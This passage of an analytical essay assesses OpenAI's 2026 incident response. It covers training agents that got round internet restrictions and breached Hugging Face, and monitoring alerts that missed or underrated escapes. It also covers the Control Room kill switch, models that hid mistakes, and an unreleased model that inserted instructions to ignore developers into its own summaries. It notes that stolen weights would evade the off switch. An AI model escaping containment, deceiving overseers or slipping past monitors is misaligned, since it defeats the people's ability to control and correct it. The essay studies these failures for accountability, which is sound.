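Six days after telling Australia, OpenAI published its own disclosure deadlines. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing a new process for staff to report problems. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI promised to disclose simple cases publicly within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Cases that involve other organizations can take longer, so the new deadlines might not have sped up the Medicare report. By late October, OpenAI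 had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

### The alarm of 20 September

OpenAI's written rule from August gave staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was false. If they couldn't, they had to pause the activity.

On 20 September an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. If the 30-minute rule applied, the run should have stopped within about 45 minutes of the agent reaching the chatbot, but it continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which caused confusion about whether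 anyone should stop it.

The staff had apparently relied on the automatic stop, and treated its failure as a reason for doubt. OpenAI also found that its monitoring system had underrated the seriousness of some similar cases. In some of them, the system had counted the agent's failure to find what it was looking for as a sign that the agent had not got out. This resembles Clarke's disqualification heuristic, because it treated a failed search as evidence of safety.

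Even so, the alert in September came after 15 minutes, whereas in July agents had been back on the internet for eleven days before an alert exposed them. The time from alert to shutdown fell less sharply, from five and a half hours to a little over two. The incidents differed in scale, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that OpenAI had improved its detection far more than its decision-making.

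OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The August rule covered only the activity that set off the alarm, so the wider halt was another ad hoc decision. During the halt, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environment, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October. The model involved was not returned to training. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. They said they had not verified the company's fixes.

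Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI later cited this as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards. The decision was a judgment under a general policy, and OpenAI has not identified a specific threshold that the model crossed. It is still some of the best evidence in the company's favour, because it came before any customer had used the model, whereas most of the pauses followed an incident.

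### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, its central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that a model must keep getting permission to produce output. Once someone orders a job to stop, the system refuses it permission, and if Control Room breaks down, no job gets permission. Since the job doesn't have to cooperate, this deals with one of the failures of 20 September.

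CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of its 35-second limit and has not said how often it has used the system. The limit also excludes the time it takes to decide to use the switch. If Control Room had existed on 20 September and staff had taken the full 30 minutes allowed, the run would have lasted about 46 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and the switch would have accounted for about 1% of that time.

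OpenAI also replayed the July attack with its new monitoring in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it built the system. The alert of 20 September is better evidence that the monitoring works, because it was for an incident nobody had seen before.

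### Rehearsing for public anger

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately rehearsing for a disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, electricity or water. The rehearsals were largely about how the public and politicians would react. The companies concentrated on educating members of Congress because they wanted to influence any laws that followed. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months.

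A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that teams there work through a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

Companies are entitled to plan for hostile politicians and to rehearse the technical response, as OpenAI usefully did with its breakout tests in September. But if people in the industry really expect a disaster within a year, they should also be rehearsing with the banks, power companies and government agencies that would have to keep services running. Curi does not describe any such exercise.

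### The five checks

The table applies the five checks to OpenAI, the company with the most detailed record.

| Check | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People and equipment in place | Partly: staff were on call, but monitoring missed many tests | Mostly: wider monitoring and a central stop |
| Assumed a bad day | No: relied heavily on isolating the agents | Partly: assumes that one barrier may fail |
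| Exercised and corrected | No published exercise of a shutdown | Partly: breakout tests and a replay |
| Authority to act | Unclear | Clearer, but staff hesitated in September |
| Limits admitted | Partly | Mostly |

According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI told Axios that its models had advanced faster than it expected, which helps explain the poor result on the second check. The result on the fourth check is the most worrying. In the successful responses to earlier disasters, somebody close to the emergency could act without waiting. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff could raise the question of stopping a test, but they advised against stopping, and in September a written rule did not prevent confusion. A shutdown drill, in which staff halt an expensive run after an ambiguous alert, would show whether this has changed.

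### The case that these are fantasy documents

OpenAI sets its own thresholds, decides whether it has met them, and decides when a pause should end. It also chose which week of the July incident the outside reviewers would examine. By contrast, LILCO had to rehearse its evacuation plan in front of federal graders and then defend the result against a hostile county.

The companies have little experience of the disasters they most need to plan for. The attack on Hugging Face needed a company-wide response from OpenAI and help from outside experts, though it was far smaller than the catastrophes the companies' frameworks describe. Success in a small emergency is also a poor guide to how a company will manage a large one. Alyeska coped well with a minor leak two months before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, but responded poorly to that much larger spill.

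The plans also have an audience, which includes governments and investors. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That same week, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators and said the agreements supported its commitments under a White House accord. On the day OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, Asianet Newsable reported that sentiment among small investors was "bullish", which suggests that an account of failures can reassure people if it comes with a new procedure.

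Finally, the hazard can work against the plan. OpenAI disclosed that models had hidden their mistakes during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. An unreleased model in the Astra family had put improper instructions into 27 of its own summaries, including some to ignore messages from developers. Monitoring works only if a model leaves evidence of what it is doing, and a more capable model might leave less.

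### The case that they are more than that

OpenAI's pauses meant giving up two weeks of important training in August and 11 days in September, and the company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. InfoCom reports that OpenAI described its September halt as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. If OpenAI had wanted only to reassure people, it could have published a new policy and continued training.

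OpenAI also published facts that made it look bad, including the advice of 27 June and the inquiry it sent to Hugging Face as a customer. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) came from the company's own report. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but it did not have to publish so much. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes David Krueger, who founded a group that opposes the AI race, as saying "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it." That is a fair judgment of the company's conduct, but its candour is still evidence about its plans, because managers rarely fix a fault that they won't admit.

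The strongest evidence is that the changes helped. OpenAI widened its monitoring after July and caught the next known escape in minutes. When the automatic stop failed in September, the company built a better one within two months. By contrast, Alaska's field staff had complained about Alyeska's spill plan for more than a decade with much less effect.

On this evidence, OpenAI's plan for stopping a model on its own computers is not a fantasy document, because staff carried it out in September, although too slowly. Far less evidence supports the claim that the companies could manage a much larger loss of control.

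### Where the comparison with oil and reactors breaks down

An AI company can turn off a training run in seconds, whereas BP could not turn off the Macondo well, and no number of skimmers would have collected most of the oil. The plans Clarke describes typically fail because the task is physically impossible. An AI company's plan is more likely to fail because nobody notices the problem or wants to give the order to stop, which makes it easier to fix than an oil spill plan, at least in principle.

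Unlike spilled oil, AI agents can also look for a way past containment. After OpenAI rebuilt its compromised service in early July, agents found another route to the internet within about two days. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling them "rogue", because they were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them with a faulty system of rewards. She may be right about the cause, but whatever the agents' reasons, responders can't assume that a repair that works at first will still hold two days later.

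AI companies also get more practice. Prince William Sound had no catastrophic spill in the 12 years before the Exxon Valdez, while OpenAI found dozens of smaller incidents in a single year. Frequent small failures should help a company learn, as they do in aviation, but the next model will differ from the last. OpenAI cites the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as one reason safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft or reactors. South Korea could prepare for COVID-19 by studying MERS because the two viruses were related, but nobody knows how closely next year's model will resemble this year's.

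An off switch also loses its advantage if a model is copied outside the company's systems. Control Room works on OpenAI's research infrastructure. If a thief or an agent copied a model's weights to someone else's computers, OpenAI could no longer stop the model by refusing permission. It would need help from the owners of those computers, if it could find them.
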